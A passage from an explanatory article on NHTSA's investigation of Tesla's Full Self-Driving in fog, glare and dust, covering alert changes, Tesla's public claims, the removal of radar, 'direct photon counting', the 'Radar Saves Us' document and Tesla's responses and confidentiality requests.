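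To learn how Tesla made this choice, NHTSA asks for every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and for any effect these changes had on the number of real problems missed. It also requests counts of right and wrong decisions for two programs, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in their training data. With those counts, engineers could fill in the table above with real data.

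In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. This makes false alarms less annoying, so Tesla could show the alert more often. But drivers who aren't looking at the screen, who need the warning most, can easily miss it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any studies behind the change.

### The driver as a fallback

FSD is a partial automation system, so the driver is responsible for watching the road and taking over. Tesla can reasonably argue that an attentive driver doesn't need an alert to notice fog.

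The argument is weaker for glare, because a low sun may wash out a camera image while a driver with the visor down can still see the road well. The driver then has no sign from outside the car that FSD is impaired. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

The agency is also examining whether Tesla's publicity discourages supervision. In its July letter, it lists 15 public statements and asks whether each matches what FSD can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a video post that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A third promoted a video of a driver making espresso and leaning the seat back until the steering wheel was out of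 reach.

Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about how Tesla presents FSD to the public before the investigation began. In April 2024 Tesla told the agency that its owner's manual, in-car messages and an online video all stress that the car is not autonomous. NHTSA replied by email in May that Tesla's social media posts conflicted with those instructions. One example was a post about a man who had used FSD to get to hospital during a heart attack. The agency later attached the email to its first information request. In 2025 Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, raised concerns about a new function that might encourage drowsy drivers to turn FSD on.

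None of this shows that a Tesla post contributed to any of the nine crashes. Data on how drivers behave would be more useful, and NHTSA has asked for Tesla's research on reaction times, hand positions and likely misuse. The Tempe crash, in which the operator had looked away from the road, is a reason not to rely too much on instructions.

### Cameras alone or cameras with radar

Most developers add radar and lidar to their cameras, according to Automotive Dive. Tesla began removing its forward radar in May 2021 and its short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports that some of Tesla's engineers objected, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

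Musk defended the decision in messages to the site's editor. He argued that vision had become so good that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information, which made cameras alone safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice. The editor replied that suitable radars were already available, but Musk did not answer that point.

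According to 试驾备忘录, Musk has also argued that conflicting sensors confuse a driving system and that this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one type of sensor. The article adds that Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some Model S and Model X cars, but then decided against using it.

When the radar detects something stationary ahead and the camera shows an empty road, the object could be a lorry hidden by dust or a metal sign above the lane. If the car brakes every time, it will often brake for signs. If it always relies on the camera instead, it gains nothing from its radar.

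But the disagreement is also a warning that a car with only cameras doesn't get. The software could respond by slowing gently and alerting the driver, without working out which sensor is right. It could also give the radar more weight in fog or glare, since radio waves pass through fog much better than light does and sunlight doesn't overwhelm them.

Lidar would help less in thick fog because it uses light, and in the Apollo experiments strong light could impair both the lidar and the camera. Neither those experiments nor the public documents show whether radar or lidar would have prevented any of the Tesla crashes.

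Tesla's other answer is to get more information from the cameras. In April 2025 the company announced "direct photon counting", which it called a breakthrough. The notice that closed the preliminary evaluation, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports Tesla's statement that direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

NHTSA has asked for a technical description. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw light measurements instead of a processed picture, which could preserve detail in very bright areas. Suppose a sensor measures brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the processing merges every 16 levels into one, leaving 256 levels. Two neighbouring pixels with raw values of 3,904 and 3,915 both become 244, so a faint edge between them disappears. A network using the raw values could still detect it.

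But if the glare is strong enough to push both pixels to 4,095, the edge is missing from the raw data too. Tesla's reported claim also covers only glare, while the investigation includes fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved object detection.

The same letter revealed that Tesla had earlier given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The agency has requested the related emails, test records and safety assessments.

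Electrek infers that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar catches things cameras miss, but acknowledges that it doesn't know the contents. The title alone isn't enough to confirm this, because it could fit a proposal to bring radar back, a report on a single incident, or an idea that Tesla tested and rejected.

In the letter, the agency also asks Tesla for its tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions of the system, which may provide better evidence. The fairest comparison would be between cars with and without radar, driven on the same roads with software from the same period. Otherwise, five years of software improvements could hide the effect of removing the radar.

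### Tesla's reply

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. If it failed to respond fully, it could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. A week before the deadline, the company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the changes made to reduce false alarms. The deadline for the other 16 stayed the same.

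No public version of the answers appears to have come out by early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or closed the case. If the engineering analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will end around September 2027.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA may never become public in full. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its first reply confidential permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. Those parts included explanations of how FSD performs in reduced visibility and Tesla's own analysis of how effective it is. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of a later response, so that response has no public version.
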